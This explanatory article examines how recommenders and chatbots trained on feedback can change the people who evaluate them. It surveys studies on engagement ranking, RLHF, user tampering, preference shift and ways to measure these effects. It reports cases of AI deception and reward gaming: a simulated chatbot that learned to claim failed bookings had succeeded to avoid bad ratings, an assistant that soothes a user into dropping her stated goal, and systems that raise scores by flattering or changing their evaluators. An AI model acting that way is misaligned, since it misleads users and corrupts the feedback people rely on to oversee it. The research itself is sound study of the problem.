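# Feedback-optimized systems observed shaping the people who evaluate them

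## How a system that learns from feedback can change the people who give it

A feedback-optimized system is software trained or selected based on how people respond to it. Social media feeds, the most familiar example, learn from clicks, likes and viewing time. Developers also adjust chatbots using ratings and thumbs-up. A system's evaluators are the people whose responses steer it, whether ordinary users or workers paid to compare answers.

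The usual training methods treat evaluators as fixed, but what someone sees today can affect what they click tomorrow, or whether they come back. So a system's score can rise because the service got better, or because its outputs changed who was judging or how they judged. Evaluator-shaping means any effect of a system on who its evaluators are or how they judge, whether or not the system seeks that effect.

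### How a feed learns from clicks

A recommender system picks a few items to show each person from far more posts, videos or products than anyone could look through. The platform mainly wants people to keep coming back, but it can't easily trace a user's return next month to one post shown today. It therefore measures engagement, which gives it a data point for every item in the feed. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, defines engagement as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. The software predicts how likely the user is to engage with each candidate item, largely from how similar users engaged with similar items, and ranks the most likely ones first. It then adds the user's actions to the data it uses for the next round of predictions.

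X (2026), the platform formerly named Twitter, describes its current version of this in the notes to its published code. A neural network reads a user's history of likes, replies and shares, then estimates the probability of 15 possible actions on each candidate post. The post's score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \cdot P(\text{action}_i)$$

Likes and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The exact values matter a lot. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that under weights published alongside the 2023 code, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Considering only those two terms, a post with a 1% chance of a reply would outrank a post with a 20% chance of a like. In the 2025 code that the paper audits, all 30 ranking weights default to zero and the values in use are missing, so outsiders can see which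 behaviors X predicts but not which ones it rewards.

Engagement is sometimes a poor stand-in for what people want. Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Clickbait thumbnails spread, and YouTube switched to ranking by expected watch time. A deeper problem is that recommenders mostly infer preferences from behavior, which can itself change preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that people may come to like what they have been choosing.

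### How a chatbot learns from ratings

A large language model begins by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent, but it will also reproduce whatever was in the text, including the harmful parts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for getting from there to a usable assistant. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

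1. Human annotators rank several possible answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where several people ranked the same answers, the developers combine their verdicts, for instance by majority.
3. The developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that gives a score to any answer.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that answers with high scores become more likely.

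The reward model is there because human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Once trained, it can score as many answers as the developers like without anyone reading them. A common recipe fits the scores $r$ so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means people should pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. The formula doesn't include the reason for the choice, so if one annotator prefers an answer because it is correct and another prefers one because it is flattering, both preferences enter the training data the same way.

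Paid annotators work under a fair amount of control. They are typically crowdsourced workers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers choose them, write their instructions, and may check their answers against one another or against the developers' own. Nobody does this for users, who press a button when they feel like it, about a conversation that concerns their own affairs. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe the resulting data as sparse, often binary and occasionally adversarial. They want to use it anyway, because the judgments of annotators following a rulebook may not match what ordinary users care about. Companies have further reasons, which Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, set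 out: the data costs nothing, it tracks the satisfaction and usage that companies want to increase, and it allows them to tailor a chatbot to each person. (The two sources do overlap in practice. ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two answers and asks which they prefer.)

The difference between annotators and users probably matters a good deal for how a system shapes the people who evaluate it. Annotators evaluate a model as a job, following instructions, and the developer decides which of them to keep. A user can talk to the same chatbot every day for a year, or quit after one bad answer.

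### A loop in a deployed product

Han and colleagues at Meta give an unusually complete account of one such loop. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart, using a million examples from real traffic in which they deliberately overrepresented messages with hearts. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), plus a reward for predicted hearts with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

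A live test then randomly assigned users to the different versions, with at least a million prompts per version. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. The chatbot also became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and said goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of messages from the version with no heart reward and in 2.8% from the version with the larger weight. When one user typed gibberish, the most heavily optimized version repeatedly wished them well and said goodbye.

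People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant exchange, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Training made the chatbot produce more of the kinds of messages that had received hearts, including farewells. No one at Meta wanted this. It could happen without the model having a plan, because optimization keeps whatever raises the score. The same version's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

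The chatbot wrote messages, people responded, and training on those responses changed its later messages. Developers then collect reactions to the new version and train again. By then, the people may have changed too. Someone who chats daily with a bubbly assistant might get used to its tone, find a plain answer cold, and give it fewer hearts. Han and colleagues counted hearts but did not track anyone's tastes over time, so their test doesn't show whether this happened.

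A feedback loop alone doesn't show that people have changed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes loops in which recommendations change what people like from distortions in the data that can appear even when tastes stay the same. If a feed shows someone only cooking videos, its records will fill up with clicks on cooking videos, and a system trained on those records will recommend more of them, even if the person has liked football just as much all along.

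### Four ways for feedback to improve without better service

A system that changes the people who give it feedback causes auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), the general term for a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own outputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) coined the term. It distinguishes selection of users, where the mix of people giving feedback changes but no individual does, from within-user change, where the same person comes to want, believe or reward something different. (The technical papers call these "covariate shift" and "concept shift".) Within-user change covers several different things, which this section treats separately, making four routes in all.

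**Different people remain.** Krueger and colleagues imagine a media outlet that publishes inflammatory stories. Readers with extreme views like the stories, and moderate readers gradually stop reading. The average remaining reader clicks more, so the recommendations seem to have improved, even if no reader's opinions have changed.

**People are wrong about what they got.** In one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot to book a trip, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Admitting the error tends to bring a bad rating, and during training the chatbot came to report bookings that had never gone through. The simulated user still wants a ticket after the conversation but now falsely believes they have one.

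**People learn something.** Suppose a tenant reads an explainer on zoning, realizes that the rules affect their rent, and starts clicking on council news. They click differently because their beliefs have changed, but they still care about the same thing, their rent. People can also learn something false. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that just seeing a fake news story makes it seem more accurate, which presumably makes people more interested in similar stories later.

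**People come to want or value different things.** *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly and really does feel fine about it, though this would have horrified her when she made the request.

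Strictly, only the change in what someone wants or values is a change of preference. Alice's story shows how hard it is to distinguish from other changes. If the assistant persuaded her that fast food is harmless, she has changed her mind about a fact and may want good health as much as ever. If she knows the risks and no longer minds them, her preferences have changed. Her ratings would look the same either way. Carroll and colleagues point out more broadly that current methods for learning from feedback pick up beliefs, moods and passing states along with preferences. For example, someone may turn down breakfast because they have just eaten, not because they have stopped liking it. A "preference shift" reported from clicks or ratings alone may therefore be a change in any of these, and even separating selection from within-user change requires some care in designing the study.

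### When influence is a problem

A developer who trains a system to satisfy certain people specifies the goal but not the means, and one possible means is to change the people. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a recommender that its developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its accuracy by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict. For news recommendation, they consider changing users a form of cheating, because the system changes the task instead of solving it. How far a system will change its users to improve its score depends on how it is trained, particularly on whether its training takes later rewards into account.

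A system's influence on people can be good. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If the warning works, drivers brake and avoid the predicted crash, which changes the system's own data for the better. They also don't want systems to keep people's preferences fixed, because good arguments and new evidence should be able to change those preferences. On their account, the collision warning differs from the manipulative news feed because its effect on people serves the purpose it was built for. That test works well when the purpose is to reduce crashes, but it helps less when the purpose is satisfaction, because Alice's assistant passes it.

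*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that whatever a recommender shows will have some effect on the people who see it, so developers who choose one recommender over another are also choosing how to influence users. How large these effects are and how they occur are empirical questions, which researchers have studied using simulations, experiments on people, records from deployed platforms, and language models trained against simulated or real evaluators. Simulations can follow a learning system through the entire feedback loop, but the researchers decide in advance how the simulated people will react. Experiments on people measure reactions directly, though often no system is learning from those reactions at the time.

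## When a learner gains by changing its evaluators

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping advanced AI under control, the computer scientist Stuart Russell claimed that social media algorithms already change the people who use them. Platforms typically design these algorithms to maximize clicks. An algorithm can get clicks by showing people what they like, but Russell argued that it gets more by changing their preferences so that their clicks become more predictable. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so on his account the algorithms push users toward extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

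A feed gains when its readers become more predictable, because it can show only a few items at a time. Suppose a reader is equally likely to want cooking or politics each day and clicks only on what they want that day. A feed with one slot gets a click half the time, whichever topic it shows. If the reader comes to want politics every day, the feed can get a click every day by showing politics.

Zach Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that this could happen in principle but doubted that it was happening yet. Making people more predictable is hard, so Freitas-Groff expected any gain from it to be lost in noise and to be much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already want to click. The post also distinguishes changing what people want from giving them information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube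 channel may go on to click its other videos, so an algorithm can gain clicks by introducing the channel. But the channel may only have met a taste the person already had, whereas Russell's claim requires the taste itself to change.

### A two-step example

Suppose a recommender fills one slot today and one tomorrow. If it shows a user item A today, the user has a 0.6 chance of clicking on each day. Showing item B instead lowers the chance of a click today to 0.5 but raises tomorrow's to 0.8.

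A myopic learner, which is one trained to maximize only the immediate reward, picks A. Now suppose the training also counts tomorrow's click, multiplied by a discount factor $g$ between 0 and 1. The two items are then worth

$$V(A) = 0.6 + 0.6g, \qquad V(B) = 0.5 + 0.8g$$

and B comes out ahead when $g$ exceeds 0.5. The learner gives up 0.1 clicks today for an extra 0.2 tomorrow.

Freitas-Groff's objection amounts to saying that real shifts are much smaller than this. If B raised tomorrow's probability only to 0.61, no discount factor up to 1 would make it worth choosing. But this depends on how long the shift lasts. If it is permanent and the learner counts every later day, B wins whenever

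$$d \cdot \frac{g}{1-g} > 0.1$$

where $d$ is the daily gain. With a daily gain of 0.2, any $g$ above one third is enough. With a daily gain of 0.01, $g$ has to exceed about 0.91, which is demanding but possible. So a tiny change in someone's tastes can be worth causing if it lasts and the training horizon is long.

The learner also has to detect the effect. If a difference must be twice its standard error to count, a comparison of two groups of users would need about 40 people per group to detect a rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and about 19,000 per group to detect a rise from 0.6 to 0.61. A platform with a billion users can easily find that many for one pair of items. Doing so for every combination of item and type of user is much harder, particularly when the effect appears days later, mixed in with the effects of everything else the person saw. Having many users therefore weakens the noise objection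 but doesn't remove it, and it doesn't address the objection that serving current tastes earns more reward.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive for a behavior is *present* to the extent that the behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training experience, that learner would come to perform the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behavior.

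In the two-step example, B yields 1.3 expected clicks over the two days and A yields 1.2. If the platform measures performance by total clicks, the incentive to show B exists regardless of the learner. The incentive is hidden from a myopic learner and revealed to one with $g$ above 0.5. Even then, the learner may not act on it, because the learner has too little data or another item yields a higher return.

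These distinctions make it hard to draw conclusions from a recommender that leaves its users' tastes alone. It may have no incentive to change them, its training may hide the incentive, or it may not be good enough at prediction yet. In the last case, a more capable version trained the same way could start changing them. Krueger and colleagues also warn that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal an incentive nobody knew about. They produced this effect in experiments by adding an outer layer of training that selected among learners by their later performance.

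### The causal diagram behind user tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) analyze "user tampering", in which a recommender could raise its long-run reward by showing users content that changes their preferences. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize reward over a sequence of actions. Their main tool is a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects.

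In the simplest diagram, a recommendation affects the recorded state (mostly a history of recent clicks), which in turn determines the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this omits something. They imagine two students who have each clicked the same three articles about student politics. One cares about politics, while the other has friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but the next article, on federal politics, is more likely to interest the first student. The diagram therefore needs a variable for interests that the records don't capture. Since what people read can alter their interests, it also needs an arrow from recommendations to that variable, which creates a second path to reward:

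$$\text{recommendation} \rightarrow \text{later interests} \rightarrow \text{later clicks} \rightarrow \text{later reward}$$

A learner may be able to get reward through any variable that its decisions affect and that in turn affects its reward. Designers want a recommender to get clicks by serving people's existing interests, but it can also get them by changing those interests. Designers can't easily prevent this, because the recommender learns from records of how people respond, which depends on their interests.

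The diagram establishes that a route exists but not how much a learner gains by taking it. Kasirzadeh and Evans allow for this with two definitions. Tampering is *learnable* if the recommender can affect users' interests and would gain by doing so. A recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Freitas-Groff could accept the whole diagram and still doubt that today's recommenders meet the second definition. (Kasirzadeh and Evans did train a simulated recommender that met it, but they chose how strongly its simulated users would react.)

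They also find that most known remedies for reward-function tampering, in which a system alters the function that computes its own reward, don't carry over to recommenders. A recommender's reward function stays fixed, since a click always counts as a click, but the user changes. One remedy that might transfer is to model each user's preferences at the start and reward the system for the engagement that this model predicts. But someone who later became interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed with hardly any politics.

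### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues show that this difficulty is general, using a framework they call the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a learner's actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. The dynamic version adds a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The learner's actions can change $\theta$, and $\theta$ determines the reward. "Maximize reward" is then an incomplete instruction, because it doesn't specify which value of $\theta$ to use for the evaluation.

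Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use the evaluation of whoever the person is at each moment, since a click comes from the user as they are when they click:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that the training counts. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw them. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 points each time after that, so it breaks even after two rounds. If $H$ is greater than 2, the best strategy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

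A more general theorem covers settings where a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the original one after the change. If the best long-run average reward without the change is lower than what the system can get after it, every optimal strategy brings about the change when the horizon is long enough. Over enough steps, the recurring gain outweighs the one-time loss of reward from changing the person.

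Carroll and colleagues then compared eight objectives that a designer might reasonably choose. Each one either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores objections from earlier selves |
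| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no effect on preferences allowed | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The current person, for the next step only | Still permits some influence and limits what the system can do |
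| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

A system scored by people's initial evaluation can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition gets him writing. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

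These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. They also don't rule out a ninth objective that does better. But Carroll and colleagues can make the influence in Bob's case seem desirable by changing the story and keeping the mathematics the same. This suggests that the problem goes deeper than the choice of formula, because we can't judge from the mathematics alone whether the influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do so.

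### Selected for, or a by-product?

People click on extreme political content. A click-maximizing feed would therefore show it to them even if the content had no effect on their views. If the content does make them more extreme, they will click on more of it. In the discussion of Freitas-Groff's post on the EA Forum, a site associated with the effective altruism movement, the commenter reallyeli asked why anyone should prefer Russell's explanation to this simpler one. Both explanations predict more extreme feeds and more extreme users.

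Another commenter, SamClarke, replied that it's unclear what it would mean for a current model to radicalize people intentionally, given that training just keeps whichever model scores best. Reallyeli then proposed asking instead whether training would still select a model that shows as much extreme content if that content did not make people's views more predictable. If so, the change in people's views is a by-product. Otherwise, the later gain from changing people is part of why the feed shows so much extreme content. Reallyeli guessed that training would select the same model, because extreme content gets clicks in the short term too.

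This is very close to the definition of exploited tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans later published. In the two-step example, if B no longer affected tomorrow's clicks, the probability of a click tomorrow would be 0.6 either way. A learner with $g$ above 0.5 would then switch from B to A, so its original choice depended on the shift. If there were also an item C, with a 0.7 chance of a click today and the same effect on tomorrow as B, every learner would pick C with or without the shift. The shift would then be a by-product, even though it would be as large as the one B causes.

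A by-product verdict is therefore weak evidence of how much people change, and it doesn't show that the learner is indifferent to changing them. If C's chance of a click today fell to 0.5, a myopic learner would drop C, while a learner with a long horizon would keep it for tomorrow's clicks.

Researchers disagree about whether the case of item C counts as an incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues say a system has such an incentive if every optimal strategy makes people's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. Showing C meets that definition because the best strategy always changes the user. It doesn't meet Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, which compares the system with the same learner in a world where recommendations can't change preferences. Their definition is the better guide to why a system behaves as it does, while the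 comparison with doing nothing is more useful for working out what happens to its users.

Freitas-Groff suggested an experiment in which one group uses a recommender and another doesn't. Researchers then place both groups in the same environment to see whether the first has become more predictable. Reallyeli pointed out that this wouldn't show why the algorithm behaved as it did, and proposed instead letting the algorithm choose between an item that is likely to get a click and one that is less likely to but polarizes those who do click it. Reallyeli wasn't sure that items of the second kind exist in practice.

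### Long horizons in deployed recommenders

Whether any of this applies to real products depends partly on whether companies train recommenders to maximize later rewards. Some have. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe a system at Facebook that decides whether to send a push notification to someone's phone. The earlier system predicted immediate responses, such as clicks, and combined them into a score. Its replacement used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward from each available action, with later rewards discounted. (In the two-step example, the values of A and B are Q-values.) It sends a notification when

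$$\text{sigmoid}\big(Q(\text{send}) - Q(\text{drop})\big) \geq \text{threshold}$$

where the sigmoid function squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The system earned reward for interactions and activity on Facebook and paid a penalty for each notification sent. Facebook retrained it daily on data from people who had been exposed to it. In a live test it began level with the old system and then pulled ahead, and Facebook adopted it for certain types of notification. A separate mechanism kept its mix of sending and dropping close to the old system's, so the gain probably didn't come from just sending more.

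A second model handled notifications to people who run Facebook pages. Its training data covered several weeks, so that it could identify which of these people would stay active if Facebook kept notifying them.

Training like this could reward a notification for building a habit of opening the app. But sending or dropping a notification is a narrow way to influence someone, and Gauci and colleagues report people's activity, not changes in what they want. Flodorner, a commenter on the forum, became more worried about recommenders after reading the paper, but noted that a method with no planning might have worked just as well.

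*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a test of longer horizons on YouTube's main recommendations. The existing system ranked videos by predicted immediate engagement. The researchers replaced that prediction with an estimate of cumulative engagement over a capped number of days. They trained the new model to predict the engagement from a clicked video plus the long-term value of what the user would probably click on the next visit to the homepage. The network design and input data were otherwise unchanged, so the test isolated the effect of the longer horizon fairly well.

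The new system ran for three weeks on a small share of users, who watched for longer per session than users of the existing system. The increase fits equally well with changed tastes, better guesses about what people already enjoyed, or introductions to channels that led to more viewing. Moving the same users back to the old ranking and checking whether they behaved differently from everyone else would have helped separate these explanations.

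*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) used reinforcement learning to get users to come back. Because the system loses future reward whenever someone leaves, it has less incentive to drive away people who are hard to please, but more incentive to change people into users who return.

Reinforcement learning over longer horizons has been used in products since at least 2018. These papers don't show whether any deployed system chose its recommendations because they would change what users want, since the engineers measured engagement and had no particular reason to run reallyeli's test.

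### Why myopic systems can still change people

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* argues that long-horizon training gives systems a direct incentive to shift preferences. Keeping systems myopic removes that incentive, but they can still change people in several other ways.

A myopic learner will still show item C, and the item will still have all its effects on the user. Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding an incentive for a behavior doesn't prohibit the behavior, and that a learner with no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them.

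A learner with a short horizon can also ignore the later effects of its influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement now but makes people trust the recommendations less later. A learner with a one-step horizon always picks clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it because the lost trust eventually reduces its reward. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon removes some incentives for influence but creates others, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove them all.

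Finally, a learner can change its evaluator within a single step if the evaluation comes at the end of that step. People rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, and it may already have flattered or misled them. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human ratings resembles their final-reward objective for this reason. Even a chatbot trained on single answers, with no later conversation to gain from, can score better by changing how the person judges the answer they have just read.

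## Telling changed users from a changed mix of users

A change in the mix of users and a change in the users themselves can produce exactly the same numbers. Suppose 100 users of a news feed all see the same number of partisan stories. Fifty are moderates, who click on 20% of those stories, and 50 are partisans, who click on 80%, so the average click rate is 50%.

Then 30 moderates leave. The other 70 people click exactly as they did before, but the average becomes

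$$\frac{20 \times 0.2 + 50 \times 0.8}{70} \approx 63\%$$

The average would also reach 63% if everyone stayed and the moderates' click rate rose from 20% to about 46%. Someone who sees only the average can't tell which happened.

### Splitting a change into its parts

Demographers have long had a similar problem. One country may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, describe the method that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 for separating the two. Applied to feedback, it divides users into groups. If $p_k$ is the share of feedback that comes from group $k$, $r_k$ is that group's click rate, and primes mark the later values, the change in the average is

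$$\underbrace{\sum_k (p'_k - p_k)\,\frac{r_k + r'_k}{2}}_{\text{mix}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k (r'_k - r_k)\,\frac{p_k + p'_k}{2}}_{\text{within groups}}$$

When the 30 moderates leave, the mix term is 12.9 percentage points and the within-group term is zero. These values swap when everyone stays and the moderates change.

Both can happen at once. If 30 moderates leave and the click rate among the other 20 is 30%, the average rises by 15.7 points, of which the formula assigns 11.8 to the mix and 3.9 to change within groups. (Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which would give 12.9 points to the mix, 5.0 to the moderates' higher rate, and −2.1 to the interaction between them, since the group whose rate rose also shrank.)

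The method needs only shares and rates, so outsiders can apply it to published tables without individual records. But the within-group term doesn't necessarily measure change in individual people. Suppose 20 of the original moderates had always clicked on 30% of partisan stories and the other 30 on about 13%, which averages out to 20%. If those 30 leave, the moderates' rate rises to 30% and the formula gives 3.9 points of change within groups, although nobody's clicking habits have changed.

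Avoiding this requires following individuals. Let $A$ and $A'$ be the averages for everyone present before and after, and $S$ and $S'$ the averages for people who were there both times. Then

$$A' - A = \underbrace{(S' - S)}_{\text{people who stayed}} + \underbrace{(S - A)}_{\text{people who left}} + \underbrace{(A' - S')}_{\text{people who joined}}$$

In this example, $S$ and $S'$ are both 65.7%, so the departures account for the whole increase. The calculation assumes that everyone gives the same amount of feedback. If some of the people who stayed become more active than others, $S'$ can differ from $S$ even if each person responds to any given story as before.

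### How large mix effects can be

Differences in how often users post matter a lot on real platforms. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) compared nationally representative surveys from 2020 and 2024. When X users were weighted by how often they posted, Democratic voters led by roughly 45 percentage points in 2020, and Republican voters had a modest lead in 2024. Without that weighting, users still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024. Democrats kept visiting X but posted far less, so much of the swing could have happened without anyone changing their politics. The comparison doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show how many people changed theirs.

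In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2020) could follow individual accounts through 5.1 billion comments on the discussion site Reddit. They placed about 10,000 communities on a left–right scale based on which communities shared commenters, then measured how far from the center political discussion took place. From 2012 to 2015, the average distance stayed between 1.08 and 1.28 standard deviations. It rose to 1.86 in November 2016, the month of the US presidential election.

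Much of the 2016 rise in polarization on Reddit came from people who made their first political comment that year. They accounted for 38% of the year's political activity, and if they had arrived only as polarized as the 2015 average, the increase would have been less than half as large. Before 2016, about 2–3% of users moved at least one standard deviation toward either extreme over 12 months, a figure that peaked at 11.3% in November 2016. Existing users became more polarized that year, but they all did so at the same time, and how long they had been active made no difference to how polarized they were. That fits a reaction to the election better than gradual influence from the site. Reddit did little to personalize what people saw, so this isn't a test of a learning recommender, but it shows how misleading a platform average can be.

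The mix can also take a long time to settle. Companies usually compare a new recommender with the old one in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one or the other for a limited period. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a platform where people keep joining and leaving, and better recommendations make them less likely to leave. In one simulation, where users' tastes never change, a new algorithm raises recommendation quality from 0.25 to 0.44 for a poorly served group and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for a larger, well-served group. Calculated from Ma's formulas, average quality rises from 0.625 to about 0.637 at first, so an A/B test would favor the new algorithm. But well-served users now leave slightly faster, and as the mix of users shifts, the average eventually settles at about 0.611.

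### When the same person clicks differently

Following the same people takes care of the mix, but a change in someone's clicks still doesn't show that they want something different.

Users who seem to have acquired a new taste may have had it all along, as Freitas-Groff suggested of people who discover a new YouTube channel. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) use such latent demand to explain why a campaign of celebrity bedtime reminders led people to watch more videos. A test of preference change therefore needs to measure people's reactions to the relevant content before the feed starts showing it regularly. New information causes a similar problem. For example, a tenant might start following council news after learning how zoning affects rent. To detect this, researchers have to ask people what they believe as well as what they like.

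Clicks also depend on what the feed offers. Someone who clicks on one in ten items, whether about politics or cooking, will split their clicks evenly if the feed shows 50 items of each kind. If it shows 90 political items and 10 cooking items, 90% of their clicks will go to politics, even though their tastes haven't changed. A change in what the feed offers can outlast the system that caused it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that exposure to the algorithm had persistent effects on which accounts people followed.

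People may also open an app out of habit, such as at lunch, whether or not they still enjoy it. By contrast, *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), which analyzes experiments at Microsoft, describes novelty as a desire to use new technology, one that tends to fade over time. A short test may therefore detect an effect that would have disappeared by itself. People also get older and live through elections, so some of their tastes would have changed without any recommender.

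### People who click to steer the feed

People may also change what they click on because they know the system is learning from them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analyzed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extremely unusual ways. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip each song. The player chose songs at random, so people's actions didn't affect what they heard, and only the instructions differed.

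Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. A control group received no such information. Participants who heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, those who heard about listening time rated 6.4, and the control group fell in between. Because participants were assigned at random, the groups should have had similar tastes, yet those told about likes left about 80% more ratings than those told about listening time.

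The researchers also told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the rest that the study was about what music the general population likes. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs, skipped three more within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster.

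Participants might just have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because people who were told about listening time used likes and dislikes less than the control group, although their instructions didn't mention either. That's fairly convincing evidence that people steer the algorithm, but the size of the effect may be different on real platforms, which rarely tell users how their algorithms work. The evidence that people deliberately varied their listening times was weaker, and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

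In a follow-up survey, about 47% of participants described steering recommendations on the platforms they normally use. This number is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions and the standard deviation was 19 percentage points. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated, because they liked the band and wanted more punk. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who follow accounts and share posts to make their feeds match their identities.

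When users like items to steer a recommender, even a rise in likes is ambiguous. Cen and colleagues point out that a new recommender could get more likes because people enjoy its suggestions less and are trying harder to correct it.

### What each study design can rule out

| Design | Explanations it removes | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Platform averages over time | None | All of them, including a changed mix |
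| Panel of the same users | Changed mix, if few people drop out | Latent demand, information, menu, habit, ageing, outside events, steering |
| Random assignment | Ageing, outside events and earlier differences between groups | Latent demand, information, menu, habit, steering, and a changed mix if people drop out |
| Measurement off the platform | Menu and most steering, if everyone answers the same questions | Latent demand and information, plus ageing and events without a comparison group |
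| Follow-up after exposure ends | Novelty and other short-lived effects, plus the direct effect of the menu if everyone now gets the same feed | Lasting information, discovered tastes, habits, and changes in whom people follow |

A strong study combines several of these designs. Without extra measurements, none of them rules out latent demand or new information as an explanation, so even a well-run experiment can show that a feed changed people's behavior without showing that it changed their preferences.

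Google has tested whether people learn to ignore search ads by showing two groups different ads, typically for about three months, and then showing both groups the same ads (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). Any remaining difference in how often the groups click should come from their earlier experience. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that these differences came from the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. The effects on phones were large enough that Google cut the number of ads there by about half.

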